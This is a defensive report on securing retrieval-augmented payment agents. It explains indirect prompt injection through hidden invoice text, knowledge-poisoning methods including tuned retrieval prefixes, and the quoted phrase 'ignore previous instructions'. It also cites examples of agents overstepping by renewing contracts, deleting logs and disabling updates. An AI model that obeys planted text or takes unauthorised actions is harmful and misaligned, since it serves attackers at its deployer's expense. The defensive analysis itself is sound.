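# Securing retrieval-augmented AI agents in enterprise and safety-critical deployments

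## How retrieval-augmented agents work, how they are attacked and who has issued guidance

A language model is a program that predicts what text is likely to follow a given text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document store and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, which are functions the agent can call, such as searching records, sending an email or making a payment. The model's output determines which action happens next. A retrieval-augmented agent combines the two by retrieving passages and then acting on them.

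Companies and public bodies use these agents for tasks that involve reading a lot of text and then taking a small action. Much of that text comes from outside the organisation, so someone who can get an agent to read their text may be able to influence how it uses the access the organisation has given it. Since 2025, government agencies, standards bodies and vendors have issued a fair amount of guidance on this problem. Its legal weight varies, and most of it is based on expert judgement.

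A hypothetical but ordinary example is a supplier-payments assistant at a mid-sized company. It reads about 400 invoices and emails a day, all written outside the company, which adds up to about 100,000 documents over a year of 250 working days. It also searches a store of supplier contracts, drafts emails, edits supplier records and initiates payments.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares a similar invoice agent with an employee and with conventional software. An employee checks the invoice against the purchase order, notices odd details and asks someone if in doubt. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use and continues when information is missing. Companies buy agents for that last ability, but it also creates security problems.

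### One invoice from arrival to payment

Suppose that Northgate Cleaning, a supplier, emails an invoice for £4,800 for October.

Long before the email arrived, indexing software had split every contract into passages of a few hundred words and stored each one with a note of which contract it came from. An embedding model, a smaller neural network, then turned each passage into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model was trained to give passages on similar subjects vectors that point in similar directions.

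When the invoice comes in, a layer of software known as the harness places the text of the email in the model's input, together with the company's standing instructions. The model outputs a search query, perhaps "Northgate Cleaning monthly fee and payment terms". The embedding model turns this query into a vector *q*, and the database compares it with the vector *d* of each stored passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

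similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

A value of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means the texts have little to do with each other. The database returns the few passages with the highest scores. If the clause that sets Northgate's fee scores 0.84 and a clause about cleaning materials scores 0.52, the fee clause comes first. The score measures only closeness of subject. It doesn't measure whether a passage is true, whether it is still in force or who wrote it.

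The harness adds these passages to the context, which is all the text the model processes at one step. The context now holds the company's instructions, Northgate's email, the contract passages and the results of any earlier tool calls. In agents with a memory, it also holds notes from earlier tasks. If the fee matches, the model outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text containing the name of the payment tool, the supplier's number, the amount and the invoice number.

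The model only outputs structured text. The harness uses that text to send a request to the payments system, with a credential that the company issued to the assistant. The payments system looks up the bank account on Northgate's record, queues the payment and returns a confirmation or an error. The harness adds that result to the context and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a closing message instead of another tool call.

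The payments system therefore receives a valid credential and a well-formed request, neither of which shows why the model made the request. This matters even without an attacker. In OpenAI's example, the invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, but a renewal is a new contract, and nobody gave the agent the job of signing contracts, even though its access to the payment tool made the renewal possible.

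### Three ways to misdirect the assistant

Untrusted text is anything in the context that an outsider, or a user with lower privileges, could have written or altered. For the assistant, this means all 400 of the day's invoices and emails, and possibly part of the contract store, if supplier documents end up there.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will later read, rather than typing them into the system, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. For example, an attacker could send an invoice with a line of white text on a white background that says to change Northgate's bank account to a given number before paying. A clerk would not see the line, but the software that extracts text from the file would pass it to the model, which may well output the tool call that edits the supplier record. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection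 (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

An attacker can also mislead the assistant without giving it instructions. Suppose a forged "Amendment 3" to the Northgate contract, giving the monthly fee as £7,800, gets into the contract store, perhaps because the assistant files attachments that look like contracts, or because a junior account has upload rights. When an invoice for £7,800 arrives, the search returns the amendment because it closely matches the subject, and the invoice appears to be in order. This is called knowledge poisoning, which means adding or altering documents in a retrieval store so that the system gives answers an attacker chose. The forged passage has to rank high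 enough for the search to return it, and its content has to lead the model to the answer the attacker wants. A passage that does both can affect every later request on the same subject, whoever makes it, whereas a malicious email passes through only once.

Both attacks succeed because the assistant has permissions that the attacker lacks. Nobody at Northgate can log in to the company's records and change a bank account, but the assistant can, and it processes Northgate's email. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

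*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), by ASD's ACSC (Australia's national cyber security centre) and five partner agencies, describes a procurement agent in this position. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract repositories, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted agent's identity. In another scenario, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this even when the request comes from someone outside the privileged IT group. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but they show that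 the confused deputy problem is wider than planted documents, since the second involves no retrieved text.

OpenAI's guide defines three terms that help describe how much harm an agent could do. An agent's reachable surface is everything it can access, do or send to. Its blast radius is the harm still possible with all enforced controls in place if the agent is mistaken or manipulated. Its maximum completed effect is the worst outcome it can bring about before someone or something else has to make a separate decision. The payments assistant currently has no controls beyond its credential. One of its tools edits the bank account on a supplier's record, and another pays whatever account is on the record. Its maximum completed effect is therefore a payment, of any size the payments system accepts, to an account the attacker chose. This is a consequential action, meaning one that is costly, regulated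 or hard to reverse.

### Why nothing in the model separates instructions from data

Software engineers have met planted instructions before, and the best-known case is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A careless program builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed:

`SELECT * FROM suppliers WHERE name = '[visitor's text]'`

A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early, and the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. The condition is now true for every row, so the visitor gets the whole table. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the input, and the database engine parses the command before filling the placeholder, so it can only treat the input as a value, not as part of the command.

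A language model has no such step. It receives the whole context as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token:

P(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ)

That sequence contains the company's instruction to pay only verified accounts and the attacker's white-on-white line, and both affect the output through the same calculation. Developers mark where their instructions end and outside text begins, and model makers train their models to give the marked instructions more weight. But the marks are also tokens in the sequence, and training makes some outputs less probable without ruling any out.

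David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, grants that prompt injection and SQL injection look alike, since in both an attacker supplies data that the system treats as an instruction. But he objects to what the comparison leads people to expect. He has noticed that many security professionals with a background in web applications assume the two are conceptually similar. Engineers who believe that will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, or for a product marketed as one. He thinks no equivalent exists, and he advises wariness of anything claimed to "stop" prompt injection.

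He would prefer people to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making the program check the requester's authority before it acts. He argues that with a language model, an organisation can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and that if it cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. For planning, he assumes that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. In the example, that attacker would have access to the supplier records and the payment screen.

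Present models enforce no boundary because of how they compute. It is less certain that no future model will enforce one. David C words this as a forecast, writing that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and a new architecture could prove him wrong. Designers can still put the missing boundary in the system around the model, using deterministic controls, which are rules that ordinary software enforces in the same way whatever the model outputs. He recommends that designers put more effort into these controls than into keeping malicious text away from the model.

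He notes that researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of them had mitigated the risk. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults. He worries that organisations are repeating this pattern by building language models into most of their applications before adding defences.

### Who has issued guidance, and what weight it carries

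None of the documents that deal most directly with these attacks is a law. The nearest thing to a binding text comes from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. It issued *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. That version now has a successor. On 8 December 2025 ETSI (2025) adopted a European Standard under the same title, EN 304 223, and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any standard of their own that conflicted with it. (David C aligned his advice with the older specification, in a post that went up on the very day ETSI adopted the new one.)

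A European Standard is voluntary for companies unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. A buyer could, for example, write EN 304 223 into a purchase agreement. A companion document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformity. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents EN 304 223 as positioned to support the cyber security provisions of the EU's AI Act, but a joint committee of two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards that will underpin the Act.

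EN 304 223 sets out 13 principles for AI systems in general, covering everything from design to the disposal of data and models. Its introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks specific to AI. The examples ETSI names for its implementation guide include a customer chatbot, a fraud detector and a law firm that combines a model with confidential casework, but not an agent that moves money. The standard is a sound general baseline for the payments assistant, but those securing the assistant will have to work out much of how to apply it themselves.

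*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* is closer to this report's subject. CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced it on 1 May 2026 and wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), ASD's ACSC and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is meant for government, critical infrastructure and industry, with separate recommendations for those who develop, sell and operate agents. The guidance has no legal force of its own, though a company that ignored it might have difficulty justifying that decision after a breach.

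The agencies sort the risks into five classes. Privilege risks arise when an agent's access violates the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Design and configuration risks come from poor set-up, such as software that checks permissions once at start-up and keeps relying on the result after it is out of date. Behaviour risks cover agents that an attacker manipulates and agents that reach a goal in a way nobody wanted. The agencies give the example of an agent that maximises a system's uptime by disabling security updates to avoid reboots. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components, through which one error can spread. Accountability risks concern tracing a failure to its cause. If several agents were involved in a wrong payment, for example, fragmented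 logs may make it hard to establish which of them caused it.

The five classes overlap. Planted instructions appear under behaviour and again under structure, where a malicious tool injects them into the system, so anyone using the classes as a checklist is likely to meet the same attack more than once. The agencies illustrate each class with a hypothetical scenario and report no trials of the measures they recommend. They write that existing evaluation methods can react to minor changes of meaning and only partly capture real deployments, which leaves reliable validation "nearly impossible".

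OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for its lists of common software flaws. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025 and designed the entries as responses to incidents. The first entry, agent goal hijack, responds to cases in which hidden prompts made office assistants leak data. OWASP describes the list as peer-reviewed and the work of more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. The list has no legal force and the choice of ten entries is a matter of judgement, but the incidents give it some basis in real events.

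OpenAI published its enterprise guide in August 2026 for chief information security officers and other technical decision-makers. Of all these documents, it comes closest to the payments assistant. It is also the one with a commercial interest behind it, because OpenAI sells the models and would like companies to deploy more agents. That interest shows in places. OpenAI says that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome, which may be fair but is also convenient for a supplier. In the closing pages, it looks forward to "increasingly ambitious and productive goals", whereas ASD's ACSC and its partners would keep agents to low-risk tasks. OpenAI is still frank about technical weaknesses, calling instructions alone a weak defence and telling readers to treat whatever an agent retrieves as untrusted. It reports no test results to support its recommendations.

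These documents use different terms, which can mislead readers. In ETSI's standard, "data poisoning" means putting malicious data into a training dataset, so the term doesn't cover a forged contract in a retrieval store. OpenAI has a class called "context and memory poisoning" for harmful influence that persists across tasks or users. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists a near-identical entry, "Memory & Context Poisoning", as number six in its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* catalogue.

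### NIST's unfinished work and the term "super intelligence"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has yet to publish security controls for agents. In January 2026 it issued a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-5, reports that respondents, some of whom sell agents, widely agreed that agents bring novel threats, that concern about these threats holds back adoption, and that established security practice still applies but needs adapting.

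*Securing AI Agent Systems*, an analysis of the same filings by the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that the most common request, made by Amazon, Microsoft and most of the others, was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than write a separate one for agents. NIST had already started something similar with overlays for SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls. An overlay is a selection of those controls adapted to one type of system. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI, a different kind of system, in January 2026. As of early December 2026, neither agent overlay had reached a public draft, so a supplier could not yet truthfully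 claim that an agent complied with them.

On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft attack taxonomy, SP 2400-102, and invited comments until 18 December. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), has five authors from NIST, Northeastern University, the company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute. It continues an older NIST series and now focuses on attacks on agents and how to mitigate them, with a separate index for the agentic attacks. It is based on a literature review, conversations with experts and NIST's own research. NIST intends it as a common language for later standards and practice guides, so deployers can use it to name and sort threats, but not as a list of requirements.

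The wording of these titles follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), in which President Trump directed federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order applies to correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, and that it gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but in federal documents since the order it means AI of any sort, so the payments assistant would count as an "SI agent".

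Government bodies use the two terms inconsistently. Giella found both on the same State Department page, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". NIST renamed its overlay project on 20 October but did not change its earlier publications. A search for federal guidance may therefore need both terms.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies add that deployers may find them applicable. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Actions that an adversary told the agent to take do not count as uninstructed. If an attacker hid an instruction in an invoice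 and the agent made a payment because of it, the payment would fall outside the definition. A company that copied the definition into its own incident plan would therefore leave out the kind of attack it has most reason to expect.

| Document | Date | Written for | Legal force | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David C, NCSC post | 8 December 2025 | Cyber security professionals | None | Argument from how models compute, with some cited research |
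| ETSI, EN 304 223 (successor to TS 104 223) | Adopted 8 December 2025 | The whole AI supply chain | Voluntary standard; national bodies had to adopt it by 30 September 2026 | Expert committee and consultation in over 30 countries |
| OWASP, Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 | 9 December 2025 | Builders, defenders and decision-makers | None | Over 100 contributors, peer review, reported incidents |
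| ASD's ACSC and partners, *Careful Adoption* | 1 May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure, industry | None | Agencies' judgement, hypothetical scenarios |
| Riggs and colleagues, NIST AI 800-5 | 2026 | Mainly those shaping standards and policy | None | Public comments |
| OpenAI, enterprise guide | August 2026 | Security chiefs and technical decision-makers | None | Vendor's judgement |
| NIST, SP 2400-102 | Draft, 9 November 2026 | Those who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems | None | Literature review, expert conversations, own research |
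| NIST, agent control overlays | No draft by early December 2026 | Organisations that use agents | None yet | Existing SP 800-53 controls |

### Five kinds of evidence

A recommended control may be supported by a theorem or only by someone's experience, and a deployer with a limited budget needs to know which. Recommendations in this field rely on five kinds of support.

*Proof under stated assumptions* is a mathematical argument that a property holds for every possible input. For instance, one might prove that no text in an invoice can alter the account number that reaches the payment tool. Such a proof covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but it fails if an assumption fails, for example because the software differs from the design or an employee approves a forged supplier record. Some proofs are more relevant to policy than to a single control. In June 2026, NIST (2026) presented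 a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, in support of a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating.

*Field data* are records from real deployments, such as incidents, near misses and payments that someone stopped in time. Only they show what real attackers do. But they omit attacks that nobody noticed, companies choose what to disclose, and an incident shows that something can happen but not how often.

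In *adaptive tests*, the testers know the defence and tune their attacks against it, as a determined criminal would. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A high rate is evidence of a weak defence, but a low rate is harder to interpret because it depends on how skilled the testers were and how long they tried.

*Fixed tests* use a list of attacks written in advance. They are inexpensive and repeatable, and they let buyers compare products on equal terms. They also tend to overstate how well a defence works, because real attackers are not limited to the list. David C points out, in discussing filters that block known phrases, that there are endless ways to reword an attack.

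A low attack success rate from either sort of test can be falsely reassuring. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for a hundred attempts. An attacker who reworks the message after each failure may do better, and a hundred extra emails over a month would be hard to notice among 400 outside documents a day.

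*Expert judgement* is the reasoned opinion of people who know the field, without a measurement that bears on the particular recommendation. The label is not a criticism, since plenty of good security practice began this way. The five labels are also not a strict ranking. For a payments agent, two or three well-documented invoice frauds may be more informative than a careful adaptive test of a coding agent.

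By this classification, the guidance is nearly all expert judgement. OWASP's list also draws on some field data, and NIST's taxonomy draws on whatever tests its source literature contains. The documents also cite or build on one another. ASD's ACSC and its partners refer readers to OWASP for a list of threats, and OpenAI cites both OWASP and NIST. ETSI based its standard partly on guidelines from the NCSC, which is also one of the six agencies. When several of these documents recommend the same control, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent findings would be.

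## Deciding what the agent may be used for

A company can work out much of what could go wrong with an agent before deploying it, through threat modelling. The team lists every source of untrusted text the agent will read and every consequential action its tools can take, traces each path between them, and names the control outside the model that limits each path. If a path has no such control, the company has to add one, remove the tool or give the task to someone else.

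### Tracing paths from text to action

The list of untrusted text should record who could have written each item, not where the company stores it. The payments assistant's list starts with emails and their attachments, including text too small or pale for a clerk to see. File names and sender names belong on it if the harness passes them to the model. It also includes contracts that suppliers drafted, record fields that they filled in, error messages from outside services, and notes that the assistant saved after reading an earlier email. A summary of a hostile email is still untrusted, because the attacker's words influenced it.

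*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes five classes of attacker: outsiders who address the agent directly, people who plant text in something it will read, suppliers of tampered components, insiders, and anyone who takes over a service the agent relies on. A team can use these classes to find items it has missed. For example, a criminal who took over Northgate's mailbox could send a hostile invoice from Northgate's real address, so the team can't mark email from known suppliers as trusted.

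The list of actions should cover everything the tools can do, which is often more than the company intended. For example, if a company connects an email tool for drafting but the connection also allows sending, the list should include sending. OpenAI advises reviewing tools in combination as well as individually, because an agent that can both access sensitive data and send messages outside the company could leak that data.

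Dehghantanha draws the attack paths as a graph. Each node is a stage, such as a hostile attachment, a retrieved passage or a tool call, and each arrow is labelled with the attacker's technique and the conditions it needs to work. The graph also marks the arrows where a defence could break the chain. For an agent with a single context, the team can start by assuming that any text in the context can affect any tool call. Six sources and five actions make 30 pairs, and each pair is a possible attack path unless ordinary software keeps the text and the tool apart. Some paths also take time. A forged contract amendment might sit in the store for three weeks before it affects a payment.

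Next to each path, the team writes a control that would still hold if the model output exactly what the attacker wanted, such as a payment limit that the payments system enforces. A standing instruction never to change bank details doesn't qualify, since it sits in the same context as the attack. Neither does a second model that reviews the first one's actions. OpenAI classes such reviews as advisory and would never make them the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. Each consequential action also needs a named owner, and the team should record which changes, such as a new tool, will trigger another review. Where a failure could injure someone, engineers can add a system-theoretic hazard analysis, which also covers accidents with no attacker.

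### The assistant's blast radius

Deployments can be compared on OpenAI's three measures. The assistant's reachable surface is every supplier record, the whole contract store, the payments system and, if its email tool can send messages, any email address. Its blast radius includes the unlimited payment to an attacker's account, leaked contract terms and corrupted records.

A control can reduce one of these without affecting the others. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply goes out limits sending, but the agent has still read the cases and could leak them through another permitted route. The table below therefore treats searching and sending as separate actions. It applies the measures to the assistant, with some plausible limits.

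| Action | Impact if misdirected | Can the company reverse it? | Limit outside the model | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank account | Very high: later payments go to the attacker | The record, yes; money already sent, often not | Assistant loses this tool; staff phone the supplier, then make the change | A clerk believes the same forgery |
| Start a payment | High: any sum the payments system accepts | Often not | System pays only against an order that staff raised, into an account that staff verified | Early payment, or payment for work nobody did |
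| Send an email outside the company | High: contract terms leak | No | Tool saves drafts but cannot send | A hurried clerk sends a bad draft |
| Change a supplier's phone number | Medium alone; very high before a bank change | Yes, if someone notices | Assistant loses this tool | A clerk enters a false number |
| File a document in the contract store | Medium: affects every later search | Yes, if someone notices | New documents wait until staff accept them | Staff accept a good forgery |
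| Search the contract store | Low alone; high if the agent can also send | A leak, no | Search covers only the supplier whose invoice is open | That supplier's terms end up in a draft |
| Draft an email | Low | Yes | The block on sending | Wasted time |

If an attacker can get the assistant to change Northgate's phone number, the clerk who later calls to confirm Northgate's new bank details will be talking to the attacker. A review that considers each tool separately could easily miss this risk, because changing a phone number looks harmless on its own.

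With these limits in place, the forged £7,800 invoice fails because staff raised the order for £4,800. The largest payment an attack can cause is now the value of an open order, and it goes to a real supplier. An outside criminal gains nothing from that, though a dishonest supplier might.

### How often planted instructions turn up

Threat modelling shows what an attacker could do but not how often anyone will try. Field data on attempted attacks now exist for web pages, job applications and email, and the rates differ by a factor of about a thousand.

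The lowest rate comes from the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 web archive for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After reviewing the matches, they confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 1 in 124,000. Site operators had placed about 81% of these instructions, often in technical headers that browsers don't display. In a wider collection of 15,387 instructions from this and two other sources, many were meant to make crawlers leave content alone or to expose bots, and only 13 were meant to extract data. A search for known phrases misses instructions that are worded differently, and a web archive doesn't include documents such as the invoices a company receives.

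Google searched several versions of the same archive and found mostly pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives only the relative increase, so the absolute numbers could be small. The archive also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Automatic filters selected about 1.09 million distinct pages as suspicious, and a panel of three language models judged that 58,036 of them contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent. Because the filters had already selected for suspicious pages, this 5.3% rate is a poor guide to the share of all pages. The total is still about 150 distinct pages a day for one product, so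 planted instructions are reaching agents in use.

Job applications resemble invoices more closely, since both are files from people who want something from the reader. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, ran a detector over 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. It flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text intended to influence screening. More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction, only invisible lists of skills or invented experience, so they are more like the forged contract amendment than a hidden command. Some applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, before language models commonly screened résumés. The paper's percentages imply that roughly 1 résumé in 1,400 contains explicit instructions, which is still nearly 90 times the web rate.

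The true rate may be below the 1% that Zhang and colleagues call a conservative lower bound. Their manual checks imply that about 14% of the flags were false alarms, which would lower the figure to about 0.9%. The true rate could also be several times higher. They found nothing hidden in 100 résumés that their detectors had passed, but with a sample that small, the detectors could still have missed something in as many as 3% of the résumés they passed.

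There are counts of injection attempts by email, but no good rate. Touil (2026), in *Microsoft*, a news item on the email site SMTPedia, reports that Microsoft's Defender filter caught almost 10,000 attempts in four weeks. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) puts phishing emails at about 7.6 billion for the quarter, or some 2.3 billion in four weeks. That would be about one detected injection for every 230,000 phishing emails. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different periods and perhaps different customers. Microsoft offers the injection detection only to organisations with Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5, and the filter counts only the attempts it recognises.

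Hidden text in an email isn't always aimed at an agent, either. Microsoft (2026) searched for emails with invisible characters, which can carry instructions to a model, and found phishing emails that used them to get past filters. Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in June for the email-security company Sublime Security that almost all the injections they were seeing tried to make AI security tools return a harmless verdict (*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*). None of these measurements covers contract stores or shared drives.

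### Why the average is a poor guide

The assistant reads 100,000 documents a year. If 1 in 100,000 is hostile, which is close to the web figure, it would read one hostile document a year on average, with about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of reading none. It would read about 70 a year at the résumé rate for explicit instructions, and about 1,000 at the rate for all hidden text.

Even a correct average would be a poor guide to the company's risk, because attackers choose their targets. Suppose 1,000 companies each process 100,000 documents a year, and criminals send 100 hostile emails to each of ten of them. That makes 1,000 hostile documents in 100 million, which is again 1 in 100,000. But 990 companies receive none, and an attacker who sends a hundred emails to one company can learn from the failures.

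Criminals have already tried prompt injection on people who pay invoices. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails carried invoices for around $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity company and mostly went to financial controllers. They posed as messages from the target's co-founder or chief executive, included invented reply chains, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. Invisible text, in a one-pixel white font and encoded in characters that don't display, gave instructions to any AI agent processing the mailbox. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, another email-security company, had found phishing emails aimed at both people and AI assistants earlier that month.

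The rate also depends on what the agent can do. Attackers have reason to repeatedly target an assistant that can change bank accounts, but little reason to target one that only sorts invoices into folders. Prevalence figures may help a company estimate how many alerts its staff will have to handle, but they don't justify leaving attackers a way to trigger a large payment.

### Which tasks suit an agent

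Published guidance differs on how much of this work an agent should do. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They note that security tools for agents have gaps, that the relevant standards are immature, and that models may behave differently when they are being evaluated. A company that believes it has made a high-risk use safe may therefore be wrong and have no reliable way to find out. Restricting agents to low-risk tasks limits the damage from such a mistake.

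"Low-risk" can describe a task before or after controls are applied. Someone who judges the risk before controls would rule out the payments assistant altogether, because it handles money and confidential contracts. Someone who judges it after controls could accept the assistant once the payments system enforced the limits in the table.

The agencies also ask whether a company needs an agent for the job, since simplifying or dropping a low-value process may carry less risk. Northgate charges the same fee every month, so the company could pay it by standing order. Other suppliers could enter their invoices in a web form, and conventional software could match them to orders. If three quarters of the documents bypassed the assistant, it would read 25,000 a year instead of 100,000. A determined attacker would still use email, but the company could check the remaining emails more carefully.

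David C judges a use by whether the company could tolerate the risk that remains, rather than limiting agents to a class of tasks. He also repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Northgate is entitled to submit an invoice and ask when the company will pay it, so the assistant could do only those things while processing Northgate's email. The rule is easy to apply, but it rules out much of what the company hoped to automate.

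OpenAI would start with a narrow purpose and widen access in stages as evidence accumulates that the limits work. It argues that controls which obstruct legitimate work push people towards less governed alternatives. For example, a clerk who isn't allowed to use the assistant may paste invoices into a personal chatbot account, where the clerk's employer has no controls. The argument is plausible, though OpenAI gives no figures for it.

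An uneventful pilot is very weak evidence that an assistant is secure. If the assistant encounters one hostile document a year on average, it has a 78% chance (e⁻⁰·²⁵) of encountering none in its first three months, even if it has no defences. Deliberately attacking the assistant's limits is a much better test.

The positions differ less on individual actions than on the job as a whole. Drafting replies is acceptable under all of them, and so is reading invoices, unless the company counts invoices as sensitive. Changing bank accounts is a poor task to give the agent under any of them, because it is rare, the possible loss is large, and a clerk can do it in minutes. Payments are harder to classify, but OpenAI's own checklist calls for an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. So even under the most permissive position, the assistant would prepare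 a payment and something other than the model would decide whether to release it.

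## Controlling what the agent retrieves and remembers

An assistant that only prepares payments can still cause a loss by misinforming staff. Suppose it tells a clerk that Northgate's contract now allows £7,800 a month, and cites the forged Amendment 3. The clerk may raise a new purchase order for that sum, and the payments system will then accept the invoice because it matches the order. The system has enforced the payment limit as designed, but that limit is now based on a poisoned contract store.

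### Two conditions for a poisoned answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first knowledge poisoning attack on RAG. To work, a planted passage must meet both the retrieval condition (the search returns it) and the generation condition (the model follows it), and the attack is designed to meet both. The attacker can't read the document store or query the model, but can add a few texts to the store. For each target question, the attacker picks a false answer, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?"

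The conditions can conflict. A passage that merely repeats the question matches it very closely but gives the model no answer to use. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts:

*P* = *S* ⊕ *I*

The symbol ⊕ means that one text follows the other. They wrote *I* first, so that a model given only *I* would give the false answer. They chose *S* to bring the whole passage close to the question without spoiling the effect of *I*. If the attacker knows nothing about the search software, *S* is the question itself. On Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset, they added five such passages per question to a store of 2,681,468 genuine texts, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time.

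That result is from 2024, and *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that attacks of this kind work only when the planted texts among the retrieved passages outnumber those with the correct answer. Later attacks need only one planted text, and one forged amendment to a cleaning contract would be much harder to notice than five.

An attack's success rate is the product of two probabilities:

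P(success) = P(passage reaches the model) × P(model follows it, once there)

A company can do more about the first, because it runs the store and the search. The second depends largely on whoever trained the model.

### Planted passages in realistic pipelines

Many tests of prompt injection put the hostile text straight into the model's context, which assumes that the agent will retrieve it. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested whether a search would return the text from among other documents. They planted one malicious text per question in each of 11 public document collections. The search never returned the text on its own, but nearly always did when they put a short, tuned string of tokens in front of it.

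Finding that string takes little skill. Software generates 5,000 random strings of ten tokens, joins each to the malicious text and measures how close the result comes to the expected question. It keeps the closest fifth, makes their tokens more likely in the next batch, and repeats this 30 times. The attacker only needs to be able to call the embedding model, and the calls cost as little as $0.21 per question.

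The attack's success depended on how well the genuine passages matched the question. The size of the collection made no visible difference. In MS MARCO, one of the harder collections, the fifth-best genuine passage scored 0.75 on average where the attack succeeded and up to 0.82 where it failed. A store with a single contract per supplier may have few genuine passages that match a question well enough to compete with a planted one.

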